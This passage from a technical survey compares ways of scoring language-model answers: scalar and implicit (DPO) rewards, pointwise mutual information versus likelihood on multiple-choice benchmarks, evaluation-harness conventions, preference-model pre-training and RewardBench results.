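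For questions with a right answer, the label can be correct or incorrect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an outcome reward model as having a head that estimates, after every token, the probability that the solution is correct. Each solution has its own label, so these scores can also be interpreted without comparing solutions.

Go and colleagues object that people can't tell from a single learned number what produced it. They prompted a language model to rate each answer on 13 named features, such as factuality, readability and "too long", and fitted one weight per feature with the Bradley–Terry formula. The final score is a weighted sum, as with a scalar head, but people can read what each entry stands for. However, a quality missing from the list can affect the score only through the listed features.

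### The reward inside a trained language model

A language model can also learn from preference pairs without a new head. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), start from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to raise the average reward while keeping the model close to a reference model. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the model's own answers, of how much more log-probability the model gives an answer than the reference model does. For one question, training should maximise

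Σₐ P(a | q) [ r(q, a) − β log( P(a | q) / P_ref(a | q) ) ]

where β sets the cost of moving away from the reference model. The solution is to reweight the reference model's answers by their reward:

P*(a | q) = P_ref(a | q) × exp( r(q, a) / β ) / Z(q)

Z(q) is the sum of P_ref(a | q) × exp(r(q, a)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

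r(q, a) = β log( P*(a | q) / P_ref(a | q) ) + β log Z(q)

Substituting this expression into the goal gives β log Z(q) minus β times the KL divergence between P and P*. Training cannot change the first term. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when P equals P*, so P* is the best choice.

Nobody can compute Z(q) for a real language model, because it covers every possible answer. But it depends only on the question, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another:

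r(q, C) − r(q, B) = β log( P*(C | q) / P_ref(C | q) ) − β log( P*(B | q) / P_ref(B | q) )

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) substitutes this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss, replacing P* with the model being trained. An answer's implicit reward is its log-ratio multiplied by β.

Suppose the reference model gives C a log-probability of −21.6 and B a log-probability of −16.0, as in the earlier table, and training changes these to −15.6 and −20.0. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.6 for C and −0.4 for B. The gap is 1.0, so the predicted preference for C is again 0.73 and the loss is 0.31.

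Implicit reward and probability can rank the same answers differently. If training had moved C only to −20.6 and B to −19.0, C would have the higher implicit reward (0.1 against −0.3), but the model would still be about five times as likely to write B. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every wrong one even if the model almost never writes a correct answer.

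The implicit reward leaves out β log Z(q), so it is zero when the trained model gives an answer the same probability as the reference model does. Its scores are not comparable across questions either. In an example with β = 1, each question has only two possible answers, a good one with a reward of 1 and a bad one with a reward of 0. If the reference model writes the good answer 20% of the time, the optimal model writes it 40% of the time, and the good answer's implicit reward is 0.70. If the reference model already writes it 90% of the time, the optimal model writes it 96% of the time, and the implicit reward is 0.07. Both good answers have a reward of 1, but the second has a lower implicit reward because its probability had less room to rise.

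### The implicit reward compared with PMI

PMI is also a difference between two log-probabilities of the same answer. It keeps the model fixed and removes the question, while the implicit reward keeps the question and changes the model:

Implicit reward = β [ log P_trained(a | q) − log P_ref(a | q) ]

PMI therefore measures how much the question changes the answer's probability, while the implicit reward measures how much preference training changed it. Answer D, which only repeats the question, has the highest PMI in the headache example, but its implicit reward rises only if preference training made such repetition more probable. Typing errors don't affect PMI, but they lower the implicit reward if preference training made them less probable than they are under the reference model.

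Unlike PMI, the implicit reward requires preference labels. Without preference training, the trained and reference models are identical, so every implicit reward is zero. Both scores have an upper limit, which for the implicit reward is −β log P_ref(a | q). With β = 0.1, this limit is 0.5 for "Rest." and 2.16 for C. If the reference model already assigns an answer a high probability, that answer can only get a low reward, however good it is.

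### Reading the probability of "Yes"

In another design, the evaluator gives the language model the question and the answer, adds something like "Is this a good answer?", and uses the probability of the token "Yes" as the score. Because the score comes from this one token after the answer, it is not a sum over the answer's tokens.

The logits for "Yes" and "No" are each the hidden representation multiplied by that token's row of the unembedding matrix. Subtracting the "No" logit from the "Yes" logit gives the log-odds of "Yes" against "No", which is also the score from a scalar head whose weights are the difference between the two rows. These rows already exist, so the method can work without further training, whereas a new scalar head has to learn its weights from labels. Developers can also train this design on preferences. Razin and colleagues did so and found that their main conclusions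 about scalar heads still held.

Other judges, called generative reward models, write a critique of the answer and then score the answer based on that critique. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a failed first attempt at this with an ordinary 70-billion-parameter chat model, then a successful one with a 49-billion-parameter model trained to reason before it answers.

### Preferences that run in a circle

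Giving each answer a single score always produces a consistent order. If X scores above Y and Y above Z, then X scores above Z. A group's preferences need not follow this rule, even when each person's do. Suppose one person ranks three answers, from best to worst, as X, Y, Z, a second ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three people prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X.

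No scalar reward can represent that circle, because the three score gaps would each have to be positive and also add up to zero. When all the preferences in the circle are equally strong, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest if all three answers get the same score.

A model that reads both answers together can represent circles, but its verdict may depend on which answer comes first, and comparing 16 answers with one another takes 120 comparisons. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2025), propose a general preference model that processes each answer once and gives it a vector instead of a number. In the simplest case the vector has two entries, x and y, and the preference for answer i over answer j is

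s(i over j) = xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ

The logistic function σ turns s into a probability. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of s, so the order of presentation does not affect which answer is preferred. If y is 1 for every answer, the formula becomes xᵢ − xⱼ, which is the Bradley–Terry model with x as the score. If the three vectors instead have length one and point 120 degrees apart, each answer beats the next with probability 0.70 (s = 0.87). With enough pairs of entries, the model can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences.

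Zhang and colleagues built four datasets with circular preferences, such as honest over truthful, truthful over helpful, and helpful over honest. Their model predicted 100% of the preferences, while a Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%. A model that gives each answer a single score can get at most about 67% right when the three comparisons are equally common, because any fixed order of three answers matches at most two of them.

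These datasets show that the model can represent circles, but they don't show that real preferences contain many of them. On RewardBench, the best versions raised the average from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter model. Most RewardBench prompts have only one pair of answers, which cannot form a circle, so the improvement probably comes from something else, such as the larger head.

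The model also does not determine which answer in a circle is best. To train a language model with it, Zhang and colleagues average each answer's preference score against a sample of other answers. In the three-way circle, that average is zero for all three answers. The average is again a single number for each answer, and it depends on which other answers are sampled.

### Where length can enter

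A scalar head does not sum over tokens, so extra words do not automatically change the score. But the hidden representation can carry information about length, and training will make the head use it if that lowers the loss. Suppose the chosen answer is the longer one in 60% of training pairs. A model that scores only on length, always giving the longer answer 0.41 points more, has an average loss of 0.673, compared with 0.693 for a model that gives both answers the same score. If annotators preferred short answers, the same process would produce a bias toward short answers. Regression models and "Yes" judges can learn a length bias in the same way. Adding a separate verbosity rating does not stop raters from giving longer answers higher marks for helpfulness.

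Vector scores don't prevent a language model from learning to write longer answers. After three rounds of training against an 8-billion-parameter general preference model, which uses vector scores, Zhang and colleagues' language model averaged 3,249 tokens per answer, compared with 1,969 after the same training against a Bradley–Terry model of the same size. Training with the general preference model gave a higher win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, 41.5% to 38.6%, but a lower one after correcting for length, 39.0% to 40.4%.

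With an implicit reward, length is part of the formula, because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens:

implicit reward = β Σᵢ [ log P_trained(aᵢ | q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁) − log P_ref(aᵢ | q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁) ]

Suppose preference training adds 0.05 to the log-probability of each token in a polite, careful style. With β = 0.1, the reward rises by 0.1 for a 20-token answer in that style and by 1.0 for a 200-token answer. If training lowers the log-probabilities instead, the longer answer loses more. Dividing the reward by the number of tokens would remove this effect, but it would no longer match the derivation, which requires the full sum.

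## Experiments on multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice tests allow a clean comparison of likelihood and PMI because the options are fixed, one of them is correct, and the evaluator changes only the formula that turns a language model's probabilities into scores.

### Two words for one idea

A language model spreads its probability over every possible text, not just the listed options. Suppose the question is "What do programmers write code on?" and the options are "PC" and "typewriter". The model might give "computer" a probability of 0.50, "PC" 0.10 and "typewriter" 0.15. "Computer" and "PC" both express the right answer and together have a probability of 0.60, but "computer" is not on the list, so scoring by likelihood selects "typewriter".

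Holtzman and colleagues named this problem surface form competition. In an example from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, a person wants to submerge himself in water. The sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but it loses probability to "bathtub", which is not one of the options.

Their remedy is domain-conditional PMI, which is conditional PMI with a short task text, such as "the answer is:", as the shared context. If "PC" has a probability of 0.001 after that text and "typewriter" has 0.003, the question makes "PC" 100 times as probable and "typewriter" 50 times as probable, so PMI picks "PC".

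The correction is exact under one condition. Write z for the short text, and suppose that "PC" takes the same share s of the idea's probability with and without the question. The share then cancels:

P("PC" | q) / P("PC" | z) = s P(idea | q) / ( s P(idea | z) ) = P(idea | q) / P(idea | z)

This leaves the PMI of the idea, which can rank options differently from the idea's probability. If "typewriter" had a probability of 0.001 after "the answer is:", its ratio would be 150 and it would have the highest PMI, even though the model gives the idea of a computer four times the probability after the question. PMI removes the competition between wordings but favours ideas that are improbable without the question.

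### The size of the gains

In OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, Brown and colleagues scored most tasks by the sum or mean of log-probabilities, but they used a similar correction for a few sets of exam-style questions. They divided each answer's probability given the question by its probability after only "Answer:" or "A:". Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) reported in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that this correction improved results on only 5 of 17 datasets.

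Holtzman and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, with four sizes of GPT-2 and four of GPT-3 on 16 test sets. They gave the models no worked examples in the main experiments. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters, on nine of those sets.

| Test set | Task | Sum | Mean per token | Domain-conditional PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Pick a cause or effect | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
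| StoryCloze | Pick a story's ending | 79.3% | 83.1% | 84.0% |
| HellaSwag | Pick a continuation | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| RACE-H | High-school reading exam | 42.4% | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| ARC Easy | School science | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| ARC Challenge | Harder school science | 40.2% | 43.2% | 45.5% |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
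| BoolQ | Yes or no about a passage | 62.5% | 62.5% | 64.0% |

PMI had the best or joint-best accuracy on 62.5% to 87% of the test sets, depending on the model, and the share was lowest for the largest model. The most striking gain was on OpenBookQA, where the 2.7-billion-parameter model got 42.8% of questions right with PMI and 17.2% with the sum, which is worse than guessing among four options.

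The wording of the prompt could matter more than the formula. On a test of whether film reviews are positive, the largest model's score, averaged over 15 prompts, was 74.8% with PMI and 72.5% with the sum. The standard deviation across prompts was at least 14 points for both.

On three datasets, PMI was not consistently best, and the best rule was different for each. The mean did best on HellaSwag, where the wrong options are machine-written continuations that stay on topic but are strange in themselves. PMI cancels much of the penalty for strangeness, as it does for typing errors. The sum did best on ARC Easy, apparently because many correct answers are stock phrases. On BoolQ, most of the models did no better than a rule that always gives the same answer.

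Holtzman and colleagues also suggest why dividing by length often helps. Tokenisers tend to build vocabularies in which most tokens are about equally common, so an answer's token count roughly reflects how improbable its words are in general. Dividing by that count could act as a crude version of PMI's correction for rarity.

### Testing the explanation

Holtzman and colleagues reversed the COPA questions to test whether PMI worked by removing surface form competition, which a gain in accuracy alone does not show. In the original form, the prompt is "The bar closed because" and the model scores "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". In the reversed form, the model scores "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". The scored text is the same for both options, so different wordings cannot compete, and the sum, the mean and PMI must all pick the same option.

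For example, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the answer's log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original form. In the reversed form, the log-probability of the bar closing stayed at about −12.

Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition was the main reason the sum and the mean were less accurate, but their overall results support this less firmly. Averaged over the eight models, the sum scored 71.9% on the original questions and 72.7% on the reversed ones, while PMI scored 74.8% on the originals. Removing the competition by reversing the questions therefore recovered only about a quarter of PMI's gain over the sum. The two largest models did slightly worse with the sum after the reversal. The reversed sentences may be less natural, as the researchers note, and this could hide some of the benefit.

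*Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) also tests models by scoring the same sentence after different contexts. In one example, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns left in one version and right in the other, and the model scores "The piano is right of Ali" after each. Because the sentence is the same both times, its general probability cannot decide the result. Even so, language models' accuracy correlated strongly with item length and word frequency, while human accuracy depended on these little or not at all. Fixing the scored text therefore does not make a test independent of word frequency, which can also affect how well a model uses the context.

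Wiegreffe and colleagues asked how much competition there could be in the first place. They added up the probabilities of the listed options and called the total the probability mass on answer choices. Whatever remains, one minus that total, is the most that unlisted wordings could have taken. Competition cannot change the model's choice if

1 − (total probability of the options) < P(top option) − P(second option)

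For example, if "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 is left for other texts. Giving all of it to synonyms of "puddle" would raise that idea's total probability to 0.45, still below 0.55. In the programming example, 0.75 is left and the gap is only 0.05, so competition can change which answer ranks first.

The simplest way to raise the total probability of the answer options is to show them in the prompt. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried this with six models on OpenbookQA, CommonsenseQA and MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. One worked example with lettered options brought the total close to 100% for every model. For the instruction-tuned models, two examples were enough to rule out any effect of surface form competition on at least 95% of questions.

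Accuracy did not always rise with the total probability of the answer choices, as it should have if competition between different wordings of an answer had been the main obstacle. For GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, which were trained only to predict text, accuracy fell as the total rose. The rank correlation between total and accuracy on MMLU was −0.84 for both models. It was 1.00 for FLAN-T5 and 0.98 for text-davinci-003, which were further trained on instructions. In MMLU prompts with no worked examples, adding the question raised the total by only 3 percentage points on average, but accuracy by 12.

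These results show that probability on the listed options predicts accuracy poorly. They do not show that competition is harmless, because listing the options also changes the task. A base model that has rarely seen lettered options may lose more accuracy from the unfamiliar format than it gains from reduced competition.

PMI always improved accuracy when the prompt did not list the options. When the prompt listed them, PMI usually lowered the accuracy of the strongest models, sometimes by a lot. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend PMI or a similar correction for base models prompted with only the question, and plain probabilities for instruction-tuned models prompted with lettered options. They also describe PMI's penalty on answers that fit many questions as a new kind of competition between questions rather than between wordings.

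### Rules in evaluation software

In a 2021 post, Leo Gao described normalising answer likelihoods by tokens, by bytes and by pointwise mutual information (PMI). The Language Model Evaluation Harness, which Biderman and colleagues maintain, reports the byte-normalised result as "acc_norm". It also offers PMI as "acc_mutual_info", which its developers call nonstandard.

Published results are hard to compare because papers can choose among several scoring rules. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard that fixes one rule for each of ten datasets. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues tested the plain sum, the sum divided by the number of tokens, the sum divided by the number of characters, and PMI on 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For PMI, they computed the unconditional probability of each answer with "Answer:" as the prompt.

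| Dataset | Rule in OLMES | Models for which that rule was best, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | PMI | 15 |
| ARC Challenge | PMI | 10 |
| CommonsenseQA | PMI | 8 |
| HellaSwag | Characters | 15 |
| ARC Easy | Characters | 13 |
| Social IQa | Characters | 13 |
| PIQA | Characters | 7 |
| MMLU | Characters | 7 |
| BoolQ | Plain sum | 7 |
| WinoGrande | Plain sum | All rules give the same result |

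The three datasets scored with PMI tend to have unusual words among their options. On MMLU, PMI was best for eight models and normalizing by character count was best for seven, but Gu and colleagues chose character count because PMI requires an extra probability calculation for each option. In WinoGrande, as in the reversed COPA questions, the options differ only in the text before the scored words, so the choice of scoring rule makes no difference.

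On BoolQ, dividing by the number of characters happened to help some models because it favours "yes", which is one character longer than "no". Gu and colleagues kept the plain sum, reasoning that a competent model should be able to produce either word without a correction.

The chosen rule was on average within about one percentage point of the best rule for each model, but finding it required an answer key. Someone with a new set of questions and no key would have to guess whether it resembles OpenBookQA or HellaSwag. With the largest GPT-3 model, choosing wrongly between the mean and PMI lowered accuracy by 14 points on OpenBookQA and 24 on HellaSwag.

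How the evaluator presents the options can matter more than the normalisation. In the cloze format, the model scores each option's full text without the other options in the prompt. Alternatively, the prompt can list all the options with letters and the model scores only the letters, so differences in answer length mostly disappear. On ARC Challenge, Llama 3 70B got 69.0% right in the cloze format and 93.7% with letters.

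Weaker models can show the opposite pattern. Biderman and colleagues report that GPT-NeoX-20B, an older base model, answered 72.4% of ARC Easy questions correctly in the cloze format but 26.5% with letters, which is close to guessing. Gu and colleagues followed one 7-billion-parameter model through training and found that it began to handle lettered MMLU questions after about 400 billion tokens. Before that, only the cloze format gave a useful signal. OLMES therefore uses both formats and keeps the better result.

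Mixing the formats can distort comparisons between models. On one leaderboard that used the cloze format for ARC Challenge, Llama 2 13B scored 59.4% and Llama 3 8B scored 60.2%. In Meta's own results, which used answer letters, they scored 67.6% and 78.6%.

### Scoring the letter or the text

Switching between the two formats changes both the prompt and the scored text. To separate these changes, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, used the same prompt for both scores. For the question "Which animal is a mammal?", the prompt lists four animals, each with a letter. Text scoring sums the log-probabilities of the tokens in "bottlenose dolphin", while label scoring uses "(B)". The experiment covered 18 open models and 2,399 questions from four benchmarks of reasoning and expert knowledge.

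The researchers wanted to know whether a model's success depends on which letter is correct. Overall accuracy can hide this dependence. In a separate analysis of leaderboard results, two versions of Mistral 7B answered 109 and 113 of the same 250 questions correctly. One did about 30 percentage points better than the other on questions where A was correct, and about 35 points worse where C was correct.

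To measure the pattern, Luo and colleagues fitted a statistical model that places language models and questions on a two-dimensional map. Given a language model's overall performance and a question's difficulty, the language model is more likely to answer correctly the closer it lies to the question. Questions that favour the same language models therefore tend to lie close together.

The alignment measure takes each question's ten nearest neighbours with the same subject area and number of options. Let O be the average share of neighbours with the same correct letter, or the same correct position when the model scores text. Let N be the average share after randomly shuffling the correct answers among the questions 200 times. Then

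alignment = (O − N) / (1 − N)

A value of zero means that neighbours share a correct letter no more often than by chance, and a value of one means that they always do.

Across 17 of the models, alignment was 0.063 higher for label scoring than for text scoring under the same prompt (95% interval roughly 0.04 to 0.09). Including an eighteenth, very small model raised the difference to 0.091. With four equally common letters, N is about 0.25, so a difference of 0.063 is about half a neighbour in ten. This effect is modest, and the intervals do not include the uncertainty in fitting the map.

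Printing the letters while still scoring the text changed alignment by −0.019 across 17 models, with an interval that included zero. The increase therefore came from scoring the letters rather than displaying them. But scoring letters instead of text also changed the length of what was scored. Luo and colleagues summed log-probabilities without normalising for length, so text scoring favoured short options, unlike label scoring. This may account for part of the difference.

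To test whether a preference for particular letters explained the models' choices, the researchers reassigned the letters while leaving the options' wording and order unchanged. Under label scoring, the models kept the same option in 57% of 43,182 paired choices, the same letter in 19%, and neither in 24%. Most choices therefore did not follow the letter. They may not have followed the meaning either, because each option also kept its position in the list. A model that always chose the second option would count as keeping the same option every time.

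Scoring letters instead of text made little difference to how models ranked here. For 17 models, the rankings from label scoring and from text scoring without printed letters had a correlation of 0.98, though the models were fairly easy to rank because they ranged from half a billion to 32 billion parameters. When Luo and colleagues adjusted the label scores for each model's tendency to do better on particular letters, the correlation fell to 0.88.

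### From short options to long answers

All of these tests count an option as right or wrong, so they cannot show whether a score separates a good answer from a slightly better one. Text scoring also works badly for options such as "None of the above", which is correct only in relation to the other options, because the model does not see those in the cloze format. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lyu and colleagues in which likelihood scoring gave different results from scoring the models' own written answers, even on multiple-choice questions.

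Long answers also make surface form competition harder to rule out. In the earlier headache example, the four candidates have a combined probability of less than 0.01 given the question, nearly all of it on "Rest." The remaining probability belongs to replies that are not on the list, so the bound from Wiegreffe and colleagues cannot exclude an effect. Listing the candidates in the prompt and scoring their letters would avoid the problem, but each score would then depend on the whole list instead of being the probability of that answer's text.

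The wrong options in these tests are usually plausible answers similar in kind to the right one, but an evaluator choosing among a chatbot's drafts may see one that repeats the question, one that is padded, or a fluent one with a single false sentence. HellaSwag is the closest of these tests to that situation, because its options are all on-topic continuations that differ in whether they make sense. It is also the test where PMI fell furthest behind the mean.

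## Tests on answers that people have ranked

Tests on free-form answers usually rely on preference pairs, because open questions rarely have a single correct answer. In an early study of this kind, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) trained seven language models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters and scored ranked answers using PMI, likelihood and reward models. The models are now outdated, but the study shows how the choice of score affects the result.

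### PMI on helpful, honest and harmless answers

The researchers wrote about 50 comparisons each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and about 50 for other qualities. Each comparison had a question, a better answer and a worse one. They first wrote several paraphrases of many questions, but dropped the paraphrases because rewording rarely confused the large models.

A model got a comparison right if the better answer had the higher PMI. Askell and colleagues chose PMI over the more usual mean log-probability per token because the two answers often differed greatly in length, and they report that this made a significant difference to accuracy. They also compared PMI, the mean and the sum on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed so that larger models would do worse. The trend with model size was similar for all three scores, but the accuracies were very different. An accuracy such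 as 70% therefore applies only to the score used to measure it, though a finding that one model does better than another may hold under several scores.

Larger models did somewhat better on the 200 comparisons even with no added prompt. Accuracy rose further when the researchers put 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before each question, and the benefit grew with model size. The assistant in these conversations was always polite, helpful and accurate. Accuracy on harmlessness improved too, although the assistant never refused a harmful request in them.

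Context distillation can also train the prompt's effect into a model, which learns to reproduce, without the prompt, the probabilities that the original model gave with it. This worked about as well as the prompt. Neither prompting nor distillation changed the formula or the answers, so PMI accuracy depends on what kind of speaker the model expects as well as on the pair.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) may well favour a harmful answer over a refusal, because the refusal would suit many other requests. If someone asks how to break into a neighbour's house, for example, a list of suitable tools is more closely tied to the question than a refusal is. A prompt that portrays a careful assistant could help by making a refusal much more likely after this question than after an ordinary one.

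The models scored highest on honesty, which Askell and colleagues found ironic, since the same models made up information in conversation. A model can rank two finished answers without being likely to write either of them. The researchers also note that the honesty labels are the same for every model, even though whether an answer such as "I don't know" is honest depends on what the model knows.

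The set is also small. By the bound given earlier, the margin of error is nearly 10 percentage points either way for 200 independent comparisons and about 19 for 50. Differences between the categories are therefore weak evidence unless they are very large.

In a separate test, contractors talked with pairs of prompted models and chose the more helpful and honest reply, about 6,000 times in total. They consistently preferred larger models up to 13 billion parameters, but chose the 52-billion-parameter model over the 13-billion one only about 55% of the time. Askell and colleagues doubted that the two models were equally capable, and suspected that the contractors, who had brief instructions and an incentive to work quickly, could not see the difference.

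### Conditional PMI on chatbot replies

Ren and colleagues tested conditional PMI on 455 individual replies that people had rated for eight qualities. Most of the replies came from the chatbots Meena and Mitsuku. The researchers started from a method called FED, which adds possible follow-up remarks to the conversation. If a model assigns a higher probability to "That's really interesting!" than to "That's really boring.", the reply gets a high score for interest.

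Their version replaces the likelihood of each remark with the conditional PMI between the conversation and the reply, given that remark. It then subtracts the total for the positive remarks from the total for the negative ones. The score therefore depends on how the PMI changes when the remark changes from praise to complaint, so a reply does not get a high rating just for having a high PMI with the conversation.

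| Quality | FED with likelihood | FED with conditional PMI | DynaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Engaging | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Specific | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Fluent | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Appropriate | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Understandable | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Correct | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Relevant | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

The numbers are rank correlations with human ratings. DynaEval is an older system and the only one of the three that learned from human ratings. Its average correlation was 0.26, close to the 0.24 for conditional PMI.

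The gains were largest for engagement, fluency and interest. Relevance did not improve, which is odd for a method based on how closely a reply relates to its conversation. The likelihood column comes from Ren and colleagues' rerun of FED. An earlier published run had correlations of 0.20 for relevance and 0.26 for correctness, both higher than those for conditional PMI.

With 455 replies, each correlation has a margin of error of roughly ±0.09, so the small differences in the table mean little. Even a correlation of 0.48 is too low to choose reliably between two similar replies. The method takes about twice as long as FED because it has to compute the likelihoods of several texts.

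### Imitating good answers or learning from both

Askell and colleagues also compared likelihood with a reward model, which they called a preference model, after training both on the same preference pairs.

The likelihood score came from a language model trained to imitate the better answer in each pair. New answers were ranked by their mean log-probability per token, which worked much better than the sum when answers differed in length. The preference model had a scalar head and was trained on both answers in each pair with the Bradley–Terry loss.

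The tasks fall into two kinds. In a binary task, an answer is right or wrong, such as code that passes or fails its tests. In a ranked task, quality comes in degrees, as with summaries.

| Task | What separates the better answer | Kind | Preference model compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn to Summarize | Trained workers ranked two summaries of an article | Ranked | Far better |
| HellaSwag | One continuation of a text makes the most sense | Ranked | Far better |
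| Utilitarianism | One of two situations is more pleasant | Ranked | Much better |
| Code correctness | A Python function passes its tests | Binary | Similar |
| Lambada | A word correctly completes a passage | Binary | Similar |
| Four other ethics tests | A moral judgement or description is right | Binary | Similar |

The advantage on ranked tasks tended to grow with model size. The comparisons included models with up to 52 billion parameters, except on code correctness, where generating enough samples from the largest model would have taken too much computation.

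This is partly because imitation learns only from the preferred answer in each pair. Suppose people would rate four summaries 9, 6, 4 and 2 out of 10, and the training pairs set the 9 against the 6 and the 4 against the 2. Imitation raises the probability of text like the 9 and the 4 equally, although the 4 is worse than the rejected 6. A developer could imitate only the best summaries, but would then have much less data. A preference model instead learns what distinguishes the answers within each pair. The problem is smaller on a binary task, since every correct program is a suitable example to imitate.

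The summaries are the best evidence here because people ranked whole answers and the dataset was large, with 64,000 training pairs and 29,000 test pairs. Apart from the smallest, the preference models were also well calibrated on new summary pairs, meaning that people preferred a summary about as often as the models predicted.

HellaSwag is a less clear case. Its wrong answers are all machine-written, so a model trained on both good and wrong answers can learn to recognise machine-written text, while a model trained only on the good answers is not trained on any such text. HellaSwag also has one labelled answer per question, but Askell and colleagues classed it as ranked because the other answers are merely less sensible. They acknowledge that the boundary between binary and ranked tests can be ambiguous. For example, code either passes its tests or fails them, but its quality is a matter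 of degree.

The tie on code may not hold elsewhere either. The researchers' code models had already seen a lot of Python, which made imitation unusually strong. In 2021, another team found that a trained verifier for mathematics problems benefited more from extra data than imitation did. However, that team had only thousands of problems to train on, compared with millions of Python files. Lambada also suits imitation, because language models are already trained to predict the next word.

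To test preference models on code, the researchers generated 100 programs for each problem and checked how often the top-ranked program in a group was correct. With some of the models, larger groups eventually gave worse results, because a larger group is more likely to contain a wrong program with a very high score.

The preference model was trained on the rejected answers and used a scalar head instead of token probabilities, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from each difference.

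### Learning from votes before learning from labels

Human labels are expensive, so Askell and colleagues tried to reduce the number a preference model needs. They added a stage called preference-model pre-training between ordinary language-model training and training on the final labels. It uses preferences that people have already expressed online:

- On the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, an answer with more votes counts as better, with extra credit if the person who asked the question accepted it. This gave 5.8 million pairs.
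- On Reddit, the researchers compared two comments in the same discussion by their votes, which gave 1.1 million pairs.
- On Wikipedia, the version of a section after editors removed suspected vandalism counts as better than the vandalised version. This gave 1.4 million pairs.

Pre-training on a mixture of the three improved accuracy after the final training, even on tasks with little resemblance to any of them, such as summaries and moral judgements. With 500 labelled pairs, the gain was substantial for models above about a billion parameters, but small models did not appear to benefit. Large models gained less with 5,000 pairs.

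The form of the pre-training data also affected accuracy. The researchers turned each pair, a better answer A and a worse answer B, into two comparisons. The model was trained to score A higher with the label "good" than with the label "bad", and to score B higher with "bad" than with "good". Compared with simply training the model to score A above B, this improved later accuracy by about 5 percentage points with 500 final pairs and 2 points with 5,000.

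Researchers suspected that learning a full ranking from one website gives a model a fixed order that it must later unlearn. To test this, they made up a ranking of 676 symbols and pre-trained models on increasingly shuffled versions of it. The more shuffled the ranking, the more examples a model needed to learn the original order, and models pre-trained on heavily shuffled rankings did worse than models with no pre-training. A model that had learned only which symbols belonged in the top half fell between these extremes.

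Models pre-trained with only the preference loss did better at first on the final task but ended up worse than models that skipped this stage. Adding an ordinary language-modelling loss on the better answers fixed the problem. The researchers hypothesize that preference training alone encourages a model to rely on trivial features, such as length and how common the tokens are. A learned score could therefore pick up frequency bias as well as length bias.

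The researchers also improved results with a smaller change, adding a special token to mark the end of each text and reading the score there. Without this token, nothing in the input showed whether the text was complete, and a final sentence can reverse the meaning of an answer.

### Likelihood and reward models on RewardBench

More recently, Li scored 5,120 RewardBench pairs by length-normalised log-likelihood with eight Qwen2.5 models. The main runs used plain text for every model. A second set used the usual chat format for instruction-tuned models, in which special markers separate the user's request from the reply.

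| Parameters | Base, plain text | Instruction-tuned, plain text | Base, chat format | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 61.5% | 62.5% | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 67.2% | 66.8% | 68.3% |
| 3 billion | 69.3% | 72.3% | 68.9% | 77.2% |
| 7 billion | 72.6% | 77.1% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Ranking accuracy rose with model size and with instruction tuning. Switching from plain text to the chat format raised the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model by nearly 5 points, about as much as going from 3 to 7 billion parameters did in plain text. In the chat format, the two instruction-tuned models were less than a point apart. Scoring every model in plain text would therefore overstate the advantage of the larger instruction-tuned model.

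The format affected the size of the score gap even more. For the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, the average gap between the chosen and rejected answers was 0.35 per token in plain text and 0.69 in the chat format. Its accuracy hardly changed, so a wider average gap is poor evidence of a better ranking. Li also warns that a few very improbable answers can dominate the average.

Likelihood does better on code than on refusals, safety and adversarial pairs, probably because a bug often makes a line of code less predictable. A fluent answer to a slightly different question has no such unpredictable part, and a harmful answer can be as predictable as a refusal.

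Reward models of similar size have reached higher scores on the benchmark than likelihood. The Bradley–Terry models trained by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, for example, averaged 74.9% with 2 billion parameters and 90.6% with 8 billion. The larger model made fewer than half as many errors as likelihood at 7 billion parameters, which scored 77% to 78%. The smaller one was no better than likelihood from a 3-billion-parameter chat model, so preference training does not guarantee an advantage for a small model.

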